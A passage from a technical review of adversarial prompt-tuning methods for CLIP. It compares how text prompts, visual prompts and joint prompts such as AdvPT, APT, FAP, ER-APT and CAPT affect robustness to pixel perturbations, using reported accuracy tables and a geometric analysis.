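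The stored embeddings never go out of date, because neither the image encoder nor the attack depends on the prompt. But this also means AdvPT never trains against an attack aimed at its own prompt. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights of both encoders but doesn't know about the prompt tuning. In their main test, which used the same kind of attack with 40 steps at 16/255, AdvPT raised a ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 6.6% to 19.9%. This is a weaker test than the usual white-box one, in which the attacker also knows the prompt.

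*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for AdvPT after retraining it on a ViT-B/32 with 16 images per class. Robust accuracy averaged 2.04% over 11 datasets, at a radius of only 1/255. But clean accuracy on ImageNet was also low, at 24.53% compared with 69.1% in the original AdvPT paper. The smaller training set and different encoder may explain some of that gap, but the retrained version may also have been poorly tuned.

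APT (adversarial prompt tuning) makes a new attack against the current prompt at every training step. Li and colleagues use this loop:

```
start with initial context vectors v
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    w = class vectors made from v and the class names
    δ = random values between -ε and ε
    repeat 3 times:
        L = cross-entropy on x + δ, using w
        g = gradient of L with respect to the pixels
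        δ = δ + (2ε/3) · sign(g), clipped to between -ε and ε
    L = cross-entropy on x + δ, using w
    v = v - learning rate · gradient of L with respect to v
```

They also clip $x + \delta$ to the valid pixel range. The attack needs gradients through the image encoder, but the final update needs them only through the text encoder. APT uses a TeCoA encoder because, with the standard encoder, it either did no better than hand-written prompts or collapsed during training.

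APT has two variants. With a shared context, every class uses the same $M$ context vectors, so the class vectors can differ only through the class names. With a class-specific context, each class has its own context vectors, so training can place the class vectors much more independently. This freedom helps only with enough data. At 4/255, averaged over 11 datasets, training on one image per class gave 11.4% robust accuracy with a shared context and 8.1% with a class-specific one. With the full training sets, the class-specific context did better, with 27.0% compared to 24.8% for the shared context.

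Lengthening the shared context from one vector to 16 also raised robust accuracy, from 16.75% to 20.19% with 16 images per class. It made almost no difference for the class-specific variant, which has many more parameters even with one vector per class. It also didn't matter whether the class name came before, between or after the context vectors.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of generating the attacks used in training. Their results are averages over the 11 datasets, again at 4/255 with 16 images per class.

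| Prompt used for the training attack | Shared context: clean / robust (%) | Class-specific context: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: "a photo of a" | 44.42 / 12.30 | 43.52 / 11.13 |
| Current learned prompt | 51.06 / 20.19 | 54.21 / 20.68 |
| Current prompt, slightly perturbed | 51.60 / 20.25 | 54.24 / 20.69 |
| Current prompt, strongly perturbed | 53.31 / 17.99 | 55.10 / 19.42 |

Hand-written prompts reached 33.0% clean accuracy and 10.3% robust accuracy. Training a shared context against attacks generated with a fixed prompt improved clean accuracy by about 11 points but robust accuracy by only 2. Generating the attacks with the current prompt instead improved robust accuracy by nearly 10 points.

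Attacks made with a fixed prompt stay the same for each image throughout training, because the encoder is also fixed. The context vectors can then learn to classify those particular attacked images correctly, but an attacker who knows the new class vectors can find other perturbations that work. In another test, on a finished shared prompt trained on the full data, accuracy was 35.30% under perturbations made with "a photo of a" and 24.76% under perturbations made with the learned prompt.

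In the last two rows of the table, the attacker perturbs the prompt's word vectors along with the image. Small changes to the prompt do not measurably improve robust accuracy, and large ones reduce it, presumably because the attack then targets a prompt too different from the one in use.

AdvPT's attack moves the image embedding without using any text, so it differs from APT's fixed-prompt attack. But neither attack adapts to the prompt during training, so AdvPT probably has the same weakness against an attacker who knows the prompt.

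Neither method's learned vectors have an obvious meaning. For ImageNet, the real words closest to APT's vectors include "optimizing", "dent" and "daisies". Li and colleagues note that even the nearest word may be too far from a vector to show what the vector represents.

### Visual prompts

A visual prompt can enter as pixels or as tokens. In adversarial visual prompting, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, training learns a set of pixel values $\rho$ and adds them to every image. Li and colleagues give the objective as

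$$\min_\rho \; L(x+\rho,\, y) + L(x+\delta+\rho,\, y),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy with hand-written class texts. The first term is for clean images and the second for attacked ones. PGD computes $\delta$ without $\rho$, so the training attack doesn't respond to the prompt, as in the weakest version of APT.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a small image classifier with no robust training. Li and colleagues report that it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 16.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 27.7%. Chen and colleagues also found that a separate prompt for each class worked better than a shared one. That variant did poorly with CLIP on the 11 datasets, so Li and colleagues used one pixel prompt for all classes, with a TeCoA encoder.

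The prompt $\rho$ is the same for every image, while the attacker tailors $\delta$ to each one, so $\rho$ can't simply cancel the attack. At best, it can shift all images to where the encoder reacts less to small changes. The structure of a Vision Transformer also limits the prompt's direct effect. The encoder's first step, which turns image squares into tokens, is linear, so adding $\rho$ adds a fixed vector to each token. With a ViT-B/32, a frame 30 pixels wide lies within the outer ring of squares, so it directly changes only 24 of the 49 tokens. The other 25 change only when later layers mix information between tokens.

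Learned tokens enter after that first step. The sequence that goes into the encoder's layers becomes

$$[\,c,\; P,\; e_1(x'),\, \dots,\, e_{49}(x')\,],$$

where $c$ is the class token, $P$ the learned tokens and $e_i(x')$ the tokens for the squares of the attacked image. The image's tokens can draw on $P$ through attention, the calculation that mixes information between tokens, so a few learned tokens can affect how the encoder processes the whole image.

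The prompt version of TeCoA trains such tokens with TeCoA's usual loss and hand-written class texts. Unlike in adversarial visual prompting, PGD attacks the model with its current prompt in place. Mao and colleagues trained this version around the standard encoder on all of ImageNet, using 200 tokens and a pixel frame 40 pixels wide.

It performs poorly with small training sets. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a version with five tokens and a 30-pixel frame separately on each of 11 datasets. With 16 images per class, clean accuracy was 1.07% on Food101 and 0.97% on UCF101, about the same as random guessing among the 101 classes in each dataset. Increasing the training set from one image per class to 16 raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 only from 14.04% to 14.28%.

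### Joint prompts: FAP

Zhou and colleagues blame such failures partly on the fixed text, which describes an image's content but can't adapt to attacked embeddings, and partly on a loss that leaves out clean images. Their method, FAP (few-shot adversarial prompt learning), changes both. It adds two learned visual tokens in each of the first nine layers of the standard image encoder. A learned linear projection turns these into text tokens, which go into the first nine layers of the text encoder.

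In the notation used for PMG-AFT, with $x'$ as the attacked image, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,\big[\cos(z(x), z(x')) + 1\big]\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term, the cross-entropy on the clean image, is the only one that uses the label. The KL divergence makes the class probabilities for the attacked image match those for the clean one. PGD creates the attacked image by maximising this divergence. The weight $\lambda$, usually 1.5, sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

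The unusual factor in square brackets is 2 when the clean and attacked embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Training can therefore reduce the loss by pushing the two embeddings apart. If the KL divergence is 0.5, lowering the cosine from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the product of the divergence and the factor from 0.95 to 0.75. This effect disappears once the two sets of probabilities match, because the KL divergence is then zero.

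This is compatible with giving both images the same class probabilities because, as with TeCoA's loss, the embeddings can differ in directions that don't affect the probabilities. On OxfordPets, which has 37 breeds, these directions span at least 476 of the 512 dimensions.

FARE does the opposite and pulls the attacked embedding towards the clean one. Zhou and colleagues argue that forcing the embeddings together sacrifices accuracy on new data. They also found that, without the extra factor, some attacked embeddings stayed very close to clean ones, which they call a shortcut that reduces the loss without teaching the model much. But FARE aims for an encoder whose embeddings barely move under attack. This would be a shortcut only if the embeddings stayed close under the two-step attack used in training but not under a stronger one.

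Their comparison of losses suggests that the extra factor matters less than the rest of the design. They trained on 16 images per class from some of the classes in each of the 11 datasets. The figures below are for other images of those classes, with attacks at 1/255.

| Loss on clean images | Loss on attacked images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy (TeCoA) | 57.96 | 30.10 |
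| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy (TeCoA) | 48.18 | 26.57 |
| Cross-entropy | KL divergence | 71.20 | 37.70 |
| Cross-entropy | KL divergence, embeddings pushed apart by cosine (FAP) | 70.60 | 39.15 |
| Cross-entropy | KL divergence, embeddings pushed apart by squared distance | 77.73 | 20.34 |

Clean cross-entropy with the KL divergence gives 7.60 points more robust accuracy than TeCoA's loss. The cosine factor adds 1.45 points, but this gain could be due to chance, since FAP averaged 38.05% over three runs in the main experiment with a standard deviation of 2.15 points. Pushing the embeddings apart by squared distance instead lowers robust accuracy by 17.36 points compared with the KL divergence alone.

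Clean images can also help when training stalls early. On DTD, a dataset of textures, some runs with TeCoA's loss and eight images per class stopped improving almost immediately. When Zhou and colleagues first trained the prompt on clean versions of the same images, adversarial training worked. It seems a prompt has to help CLIP recognise the classes before it can learn to resist attacks on them. But adding clean cross-entropy to TeCoA's loss isn't a reliable fix, as the second row of the table shows.

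The direction of the projection also matters. MaPLe, the non-adversarial method that FAP builds on, derives visual tokens from text tokens. When Zhou and colleagues combined this arrangement with their new loss, accuracy dropped at some intermediate values of $\lambda$, severely on OxfordPets but slightly on Caltech101, a dataset of general objects.

In the unstable runs, the KL term fell to almost zero early in training while the cross-entropy stayed high. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the text prompt gave clean and attacked images the same scores without classifying either correctly. For example, if the prompt made all the class vectors identical, every image would get equal probabilities for every class. The KL divergence would then be zero under any attack, but the cross-entropy for 37 breeds would stay at $\ln 37$, about 3.6.

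Reversing the projection, so that text tokens come from visual tokens, fixed the problem. The table separates its effect from that of the loss, on the same trained classes:

| Projection | Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to visual | TeCoA | 58.01 | 30.66 |
| Visual to text | TeCoA | 57.96 | 30.10 |
| Text to visual | FAP | 64.81 | 35.26 |
| Visual to text | FAP | 70.60 | 39.15 |

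The diagnosis fits the results with TeCoA's loss, which has no KL term to drive to zero: there, the direction makes almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues say the fix works because the text prompt has less freedom when it depends on the visual one. But they also tried FAP's loss on visual and text prompts with no projection between them, which leaves the text prompt free. Those prompts averaged 70.06% clean and 39.04% robust accuracy, about the same as FAP, and varied little between runs. So a free text prompt is not enough to cause the collapse, and FAP's advantage over earlier joint prompts comes mainly from its loss.

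### Stronger training attacks

ER-APT (evolution-based region adversarial prompt tuning) keeps FAP's arrangement of prompts and the standard encoder but changes how training finds perturbations. Jia and colleagues argue that PGD follows a single path and can miss the worst perturbation nearby. They keep a population of nine perturbations for each image instead. Each round has four steps:

1. Move all nine by one PGD step.
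2. Keep the three with the highest loss.
3. Make three more by adding random noise of up to $0.1\varepsilon$ to each of those ("mutation").
4. Make another three by taking random weighted averages of pairs of the survivors ("crossover").

After the last round, training uses the three strongest perturbations and averages their losses.

When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points, the final losses were very similar, which suggests that a population would add little. But they ran PGD for more steps than FAP's training attack, which takes only two and has more room for improvement.

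ER-APT also reweights the clean cross-entropy and the KL term after every pass over the data, giving more weight to whichever loss is falling more slowly. For example, if the cross-entropy fell to 0.9 of its previous value and the KL term to 0.7, the cross-entropy's weight would be 1.10 instead of the initial 1, and the KL term's would be 1.35 instead of 1.5.

With 16 images per class, ER-APT improved on FAP by an average of 1.28 points in clean accuracy and 1.61 points in robust accuracy under 100-step PGD. Removing the evolutionary search reduced performance more than removing the changing weights. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from evolution itself, since ER-APT also trains on three attacked versions of each image instead of one.

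Jia and colleagues report a larger lead under AutoAttack, 40.74% to 37.45%, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the PGD results. For FAP on ImageNet, they report 41.87% under AutoAttack and 22.90% under PGD at the same radius. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so accuracy under it should be no higher than under PGD, or at most slightly higher.

To support training on a population, they also offer a theorem. It assumes that the average loss over the population is at most $\gamma$ and that every allowed perturbation lies within a distance $\eta$ of some member. They claim that the loss under any allowed perturbation is then at most $\gamma + C\eta$, where $C$ limits how fast the loss can change. The bound doesn't follow, because a low average doesn't mean that every member has a low loss. Nine perturbations also can't cover the allowed region closely when an image has 150,528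 pixel values. For each member, one can choose a different pixel value and push it to the end of its range farther from that member's value, which gives an allowed perturbation at least $\varepsilon$ away from all nine. The unperturbed image alone is within $\varepsilon$ of every allowed perturbation, so by this measure the population covers the region no better than a single point. The case for ER-APT therefore rests on its test results.

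### Overfitting to the training data

CAPT (consistency-guided adversarial prompt tuning) targets overfitting, as does ADAPT, a method from August 2026. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, argue that prompts trained only on attacked versions of a few images fit the peculiarities of those images. The model then does worse on other images, both clean and attacked.

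CAPT trains separate visual and text tokens, with no projection between them, around a TeCoA encoder. Its loss uses a frozen copy of CLIP without the learned prompts as a guide. If $p^0$ stands for that copy's class probabilities, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\Big[(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big) + a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p^0(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first KL term makes the prompted model's predictions similar with and without the attack, much as in FAP. The second keeps its predictions for the attacked image close to the frozen model's predictions for the clean image. PMG-AFT also guides training with a frozen model but uses that model's predictions for the attacked image. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, so these terms are weighted far more heavily than in FAP.

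The weight $a$ changes during training and is supposed to favour whichever model is more reliable on the clean image. The published formula seems to do the opposite. For a single image, it simplifies to

$$a = \frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(x) + p^0_y(x)}.$$

Suppose the prompted model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the frozen model gives it 0.2. Then $a$ is 0.75, so the less reliable frozen model gets three quarters of the weight. The formula may be misprinted, but if the code follows it, CAPT relies most on the frozen model when that model is relatively poor.

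Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on StanfordCars with 16 images per class:

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images (as in APT) | 44.35 | 36.70 |
| Cross-entropy on clean images | 74.97 | 8.47 |
| Clean cross-entropy and the first KL term | 73.88 | 33.24 |
| Clean cross-entropy and the frozen-model term | 75.69 | 29.44 |
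| All three (CAPT) | 76.07 | 35.65 |

Compared with APT's loss, CAPT's lowers robust accuracy by about 1 point and raises clean accuracy by almost 32 points. Most of the robustness comes from the first KL term, and the frozen model adds 2.41 points. The results in the last row match neither of CAPT's main results on this dataset (77.02% clean and 51.37% robust at 1/255, and 74.59% and 26.17% at 4/255), so the table is more useful for comparing losses than for judging CAPT's overall accuracy.

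Another comparison gives only partial support to the idea that the frozen model prevents overfitting. After training on ImageNet at 4/255, guidance from the frozen model raised robust accuracy by 3.28 points on ImageNet itself and by 2.96 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs. The gain was only 1.02 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 0.43 on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. If the guidance helped mainly by reducing overfitting to the training images, the gains should be largest on the images least like them.

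## Whether prompts move the class boundary or change the image features

A text prompt can only move the boundaries between classes. It doesn't change the image encoder, so an attacker can move an image's embedding as far after prompt training as before. Learned visual tokens help compute the embedding, so they can change how it responds to an attack. This would explain why APT needs a robust encoder while FAP gains some robustness with the standard one. How FAP's visual tokens produce that robustness is less clear.

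### The limit on text prompts

An image's margin over a wrong class $k$ is the score of its correct class $y$ minus the score of $k$:

$$m_k(x) = \langle z(x),\, w_y - w_k\rangle.$$

An attacker can replace $z(x)$ with any vector in the image's reachable set, which contains every embedding that an allowed perturbation can produce:

$$R(x) = \{\, z(x+\delta) \;:\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d \,\}.$$

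The image is safe only if every margin stays positive everywhere in $R(x)$.

A text prompt changes $w_y$ and $w_k$, but not the reachable set, which depends only on the image, the encoder and $\varepsilon$. If the reachable sets of a dog picture and a cat picture share a vector $v$, no text prompt can protect both pictures, because the model assigns $v$ to a single class under any prompt. If that class is "dog", the attacker can move the cat's embedding to $v$, and if it is "cat", the attacker can do the same with the dog's. The same is true of a linear head or a large neural network placed after the frozen encoder, since each also gives $v$ only one label.

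Such conflicts limit robust accuracy. If a test set of 1,000 images contains 300 separate pairs like this, any classifier built on the frozen encoder fails on at least one image from each pair, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 70%.

A text prompt can also fail when the sets don't overlap. Its boundaries are flat, and no flat surface separates two sets that curve around each other. Even when a flat boundary could separate the sets, the text encoder may be unable to produce the class vectors that define it.

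For the standard encoder, the reachable sets of different classes seem likely to overlap, since the attacker controls 150,528 pixel values and a ViT-B/32 embedding has only 512 numbers. But the encoder's near-zero robust accuracy shows only that almost every reachable set crosses a class boundary set by the hand-written prompts, which can happen even if the sets of different classes never overlap. Proving overlap would require perturbing two images of different classes until their embeddings coincide, and none of these papers includes that test.

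### An example with two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, so a single angle describes each one. The dog's embedding is at 20° and the cat's is at 70°. The boundary is halfway between the two class vectors, with "dog" below it and "cat" above. If the class vectors are at −5° and 65°, the boundary is at 30°. A text prompt that turns the class vectors to 10° and 80° moves the boundary to 45°.

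| Movement under attack | Dog's reachable set | Cat's reachable set | Boundary that protects the dog | Boundary that protects the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | −40° to 80° | 10° to 130° | Above 80° | Below 10° |
| 15° | 5° to 35° | 55° to 85° | Above 35° | Below 55° |

Suppose the image embedding of a dog lies at 20° and that of another animal at 70°, with text prompts setting the class boundary between them. An attack that moves each embedding by 60° can push the dog to 80° and the other animal to 10°, so no boundary protects both. If a robust encoder cuts the movement to 15°, any boundary between 35° and 55° protects both, but a hand-written prompt that puts the boundary at 30° still fails the dog. Because the embeddings are 50° apart, a text prompt can protect both only if the attack moves each by less than 25°.

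A movement of 60° is realistic, since the average cosines that Waseda and colleagues measured for TeCoA's and FARE's attacks correspond to angles of about 53° and 74°.

In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, a text prompt can tilt the class boundary as well as shift it. Suppose two classes differ by 0.4 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, and an attacker can shift each image's embedding by 0.5 along the first but only 0.03 along the second. Moving images from both classes towards each other can close a gap of up to 1.0 along the first direction, which makes it useless under attack. The second direction stays reliable because the same attack closes only 0.06 of the 0.1 gap. A prompt that makes the class vectors differ mainly along the second direction therefore gains robustness but gives up the larger difference between clean images. Prompts can change which of the encoder's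 existing features the classifier relies on, but they can't make those features more stable.

Moving the class vectors apart without changing the direction of $w_y - w_k$ does not correct any misclassifications. If $w_y - w_k$ doubles in length, every margin doubles, and the negative ones stay negative.

### Text prompts on standard and robust encoders

The evidence mostly fits this account. For example, APT failed on the standard encoder, though Li and colleagues give no figures for it. They say that pixel prompts and linear heads didn't help much there either, and they attribute these results to the methods training too few parameters, especially APT with a shared context.

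The number of parameters is probably not the main reason. On ImageNet, FAP trains about 0.42 million parameters, while APT with 16 class-specific context vectors would train 8.2 million. FAP reaches 22.9% robust accuracy at 1/255 with the standard encoder, and some of its parameters act inside the image encoder.

Zhou and colleagues trained text prompts of 16 vectors for the standard encoder, using TeCoA's loss and images attacked at 1/255. The table compares their average robust accuracy over 11 datasets with that of visual prompts and joint prompts trained with the same loss. CLIP without any defence scores 4.26%.

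| Training images per class | Text prompt (%) | Visual prompt (%) | Joint prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 14.04 | 9.01 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 13.08 | 18.80 |
| 16 | 6.42 | 14.28 | 30.84 |

Sixteen times as much data improves the text prompt by less than 3 points and the joint prompt by almost 22. With 16 images per class, the text prompt raises robust accuracy from 1.73% to 8.97% on Flowers102 but only from 1.57% to 2.07% on ImageNet, so a better boundary can protect a few images. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the joint prompt has tokens in nine layers of each encoder, while the other two prompts act only at the input.

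Text prompts can help more when the encoder is already robust. APT with a shared context roughly doubled such an encoder's average robust accuracy at 4/255, but the gain on ImageNet was only 1.9 points. Li and colleagues point out that TeCoA had already trained this encoder on ImageNet with the hand-written prompt, so that prompt should be close to optimal there. In the two-dimensional example, that training would have moved the reachable sets to the correct sides of the existing boundary. No such training had aligned the sets with the boundary on other datasets, so moving the boundary helped more.

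Li and colleagues also compared APT's prompts with prompts trained only on clean images, again on a robust encoder. Neither kind of prompt changes the reachable sets, so any difference between them comes from the boundaries. Training on attacked images raised robust accuracy on all 11 datasets, by 3.5 points (ImageNet) to 16.8 points (EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs). It lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 7.9 points. Both changes would be expected if the boundary moved to include more attacked images but excluded some clean ones.

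Some results also suggest that the frozen encoder limits robustness. With full training sets, APT's class-specific context reached 57.1% robust accuracy at 1/255, and a linear head trained on attacked images reached 56.9%. At 4/255 the figures were 27.0% and 27.5%. The linear head was about as robust as APT even though it can place its boundaries anywhere, without going through the text encoder. The results may be similar partly because both methods used the same training images and a similar attack.

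### AdvPT's gains on a standard encoder

AdvPT looks like a counterexample, because the text prompt that Zhang and colleagues trained around the standard encoder roughly tripled ImageNet accuracy under PGD.

This happens because the attack does not use the learned prompt or any other text. It pushes the embedding as far as it can from the clean one, regardless of direction. The test therefore checks only one point in each reachable set, the same one for every prompt. To pass, a prompt only has to put that point on the correct side of the boundary.

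Suppose such an attack turns both embeddings in the earlier example by 60° in the same direction, moving the dog's to 80° and the cat's to 130°. A boundary at 100° then classifies both attacked images correctly, even though the reachable sets overlap from 10° to 80°. An attacker who knew this boundary wouldn't need to perturb the cat image, because its clean embedding, at 70°, is already on the wrong side. Moving the boundary this way ruins clean accuracy in two dimensions, but it doesn't have to in hundreds, and AdvPT's clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.1% to 69.1%.

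The undefended model's scores also suggest that the attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues' PGD left the standard ViT-L/14 with 28.5% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 16/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the same architecture using its class vectors, accuracy fell to 0.0% at only 2/255.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' tests separates general improvement from adaptation to the training attack. In RAP, a black-box attack, the attacker makes the perturbations on a different network (here a ResNet-50) and then applies them to CLIP. These are AdvPT's average gains over hand-written prompts on eight datasets, calculated from their ViT-B/16 results:

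| Test images | Gain from AdvPT (points) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 10.2 |
| Attacked by the kind of PGD used in training | 23.4 |
| Attacked through another network (RAP) | 9.4 |

AdvPT gains no more against RAP than it does on clean images. It gains more only against the type of attack that produced its training embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, which does use text. Accuracy rose from zero to between 3.3% and 29.5%, depending on the dataset and encoder size. They don't say which text the attack used, but their attacker doesn't know about the prompt tuning, which implies hand-written prompts. The choice of text affects the measured accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests of APT's class-specific context, accuracy was 27.05% when the attack used the learned prompt and at least 42.0% when it used any of six others.

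AdvPT's gains are therefore compatible with the limit on text prompts. They suggest that a learned prompt can help while the attacker doesn't know it. Zhang and colleagues' tests don't establish how much of the benefit would remain if the attacker knew the prompt. Jia and colleagues' retrained version had very low accuracy, but this may be partly due to poor tuning.

### How visual tokens change the embedding

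With learned visual tokens $P$, the encoder computes a different function, $z_P(x)$, and every image gets a new reachable set. For a small $\varepsilon$, the most that an attack can take off a margin is approximately

$$\varepsilon \,\big\|\nabla_x \langle z_P(x),\, w_y - w_k\rangle\big\|_1,$$

which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all the pixel values. A clean margin of 0.03 survives an attack at 1/255 only if this sum is below 7.65. Spread over 150,528 values, that allows an average gradient of about 0.00005. A text prompt can reduce the sum only by choosing different class vectors, while visual tokens can also change how strongly the embedding reacts to each pixel.

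They do this through attention, in which each token gathers information from the others as a weighted average. Let $o$ be what a token would gather from the image without a prompt. Adding learned tokens changes the result to

$$o' = (1-a)\,o + a\,p,$$

where $a$ is the share of attention that goes to the learned tokens and $p$ is the average of what they contribute. If $a$ is 0.3 and neither $a$ nor $p$ changes under attack, the attack's effect on the gathered information shrinks by 30%.

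But the learned tokens have only limited control within one layer. They reduce attention to all the image's tokens in the same proportion, so they can't reduce attention only to the most heavily perturbed squares. The layer also adds each token's previous value to what the token gathers through attention, and that previous value bypasses attention. An attack can change $a$ and $p$ too. Adding new tokens in later layers gives more chances to intervene, which is a reason to expect depth to matter.

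Zhou and colleagues varied both the number of layers with learned tokens (depth) and the number of tokens per layer (length). They label the dataset as StanfordCars, but the accuracies are far above their other results for it and much closer to those for Flowers102. The trend is still informative:

| Value | Depth: clean / robust (%) | Length: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.6 / 19.0 | 82.6 / 56.9 |
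| 4 | 75.5 / 41.5 | 85.3 / 59.2 |
| 6 | 77.5 / 49.5 | 84.4 / 61.1 |
| 8 | 80.1 / 52.8 | 84.0 / 60.0 |
| 10 | 82.2 / 58.0 | 84.9 / 60.0 |
| 12 | 84.0 / 57.3 | 85.5 / 61.8 |

Going from 2 layers to 12 adds 38.3 points of robust accuracy and 12.4 points of clean accuracy. Of those 38.3 points, 22.5 come from going from 2 layers to 4. Increasing the number of tokens per layer from 2 to 12 has a smaller effect, adding 4.9 points of robust accuracy and 2.9 points of clean accuracy.

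The experiment adds tokens to both encoders at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the visual tokens. Deep text tokens may place the class vectors better than a prompt at the input can, but they can't alter a reachable set. Text prompts at the input also achieved very little on the standard encoder, so most of the improvement more likely comes from the visual tokens.

The evidence for FAP's gains is also stronger than the evidence for AdvPT's because Zhou and colleagues attacked the model with its learned prompts in place. When they repeated one test with two of the attacks in AutoAttack, FAP trained on ImageNet averaged about 18% robust accuracy at 1/255 on ten other datasets, down from about 25% under PGD. That is a substantial drop, but FAP is still far more robust than the standard encoder.

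### Harmless movement and smaller movement

An encoder can become robust if attacks move its embeddings less, or if they move them in directions that don't affect the choice of class. FARE trains for the first by keeping the attacked embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. FAP's loss requires only that the class probabilities for clean and attacked images match, and it even rewards distance between the clean and attacked embeddings.

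Zhou and colleagues plotted the features of images from one class of Caltech101. After training with FAP's full loss, the clean and attacked images form clearly separate groups. Without the factor that rewards distance between clean and attacked features, some of the two kinds of images lie very close together. Both versions train the model to give clean and attacked images the same class probabilities, so with the full loss, an attack can visibly shift an image's features while its class probabilities stay largely the same.

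Adding a third dimension to the earlier example shows how this is possible. Suppose an attack moves the dog's embedding by 60°, straight out of the plane that contains the two class vectors. Its scores with "dog" and "cat" both fall by half, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5, so "dog" stays ahead. In a real embedding with Caltech101's 100 classes, at least 413 of the 512 dimensions don't affect the differences between class scores. With joint prompts, the visual tokens can redirect the movement into these dimensions, and the text prompt can turn the class vectors so that the movement changes the score differences less.

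Like TeCoA's, this robustness depends on the list of classes and may not carry over to a vision-language assistant that uses the whole embedding. Reducing the embedding's movement in every direction, as FARE tries to do, avoids that dependence.

The plots can't establish that FAP works mainly by redirecting attacks. They cover a single class and compress hundreds of dimensions into two, and Zhou and colleagues don't report the distances. There is also no matching plot for the standard encoder without prompts, so FAP's tokens may have reduced the movement considerably even though a visible gap remains. Since the factor that creates the gap contributed little to robust accuracy, most of FAP's robustness doesn't depend on the gap.

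### Measurements of movement under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues' distances at 4/255 provide some evidence about retrained encoders. But they measured every distance from the standard encoder's clean embedding, so the distances under attack for TeCoA and FARE combine the effect of the attack with the permanent shift caused by training. By the triangle inequality, the attack alone moves the embedding by at least the difference between the distances with and without the attack, and at most their sum. The table applies these limits to the square roots of the average squared distances, assuming that the attack found the largest possible distances.

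| Encoder | Shift of clean embedding from training | Distance of attacked embedding from original | Movement caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 1.2 to 35.4 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 2.2 to 15.9 |

Under attack, FARE's embeddings move about half as far as the standard encoder's, or less. TeCoA's range is too wide to show any reduction, because fine-tuning shifted its clean embeddings so far. Its robust accuracy suggests that attacks do less damage than before fine-tuning, but these distances can't show whether its embeddings move less or just in less harmful directions.

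Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *TIMA*, trained an encoder with TeCoA's method and tracked the gap between the scores of the strongest wrong class and the correct class, which determines whether an image is misclassified. They calculated how much this gap grew when the attack radius increased from 1/255 to 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. The growth stayed roughly constant across training epochs, so continued training did little to reduce the additional harm from larger perturbations.

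Ma and colleagues also found that, at 8/255, the gap tended to be smaller when the two classes had similar text vectors, with a correlation of −0.685. Part of this follows from geometry, because the gap can't exceed the distance between the two class vectors, which is $\sqrt{2-2c}$ for vectors with cosine $c$. This limit is 0.89 when $c$ is 0.6 and 0.45 when $c$ is 0.9. A smaller gap between similar classes therefore doesn't mean that the encoder is more stable for those classes.

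None of these papers makes the same measurements on a prompted encoder, so there is no direct comparison between prompts and fine-tuning. To make one, researchers could train one copy of a standard encoder with FAP and another with FARE, then attack the same images in both. They would need to measure how far each embedding moves from its own clean position and how much of that movement lies along the differences between class vectors.

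Another test would be to replace FAP's text prompt with hand-written class names and run a new attack on this combination. If robust accuracy stayed high, the visual tokens would have made the image features robust for ordinary class vectors too. If it fell sharply, FAP's robustness would depend on class vectors trained to fit those features.

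## Robust accuracy when only the trained part differs

A fair test of which part of CLIP to train keeps the loss, the training images and the attack the same. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with visual prompts this way, and fine-tuning gave clearly higher robust accuracy. Li and colleagues came close to a fair test of text prompts, visual prompts and linear heads, using the same robust encoder for all three. Text prompts did much better than visual prompts, but a linear head matched text prompts when it had enough training data. Neither experiment compared all four options: fine-tuning, visual prompts, text prompts and linear heads.

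### Fine-tuning against visual prompts

Whether visual prompting or fine-tuning works better depends partly on the loss. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* reports that visual prompts do better than fine-tuning when the training loss doesn't use text, and worse when it does. This is probably because a loss without text does nothing to keep image embeddings matched to the class vectors, so fine-tuning can break the match, while a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. TeCoA's loss uses the class vectors, so fine-tuning can use its extra parameters with less risk of this.

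Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with TeCoA's loss and with PMG-AFT's, using both fine-tuning and visual prompting with each loss. Fine-tuning updated all of the image encoder's roughly 88 million weights. The visual prompt had about 227,000 learned numbers, made up of one for every pixel value plus 100 learned tokens. The table gives averages over 16 datasets, with ten-step PGD at 1/255 as the attack.

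| Loss | Trained part | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
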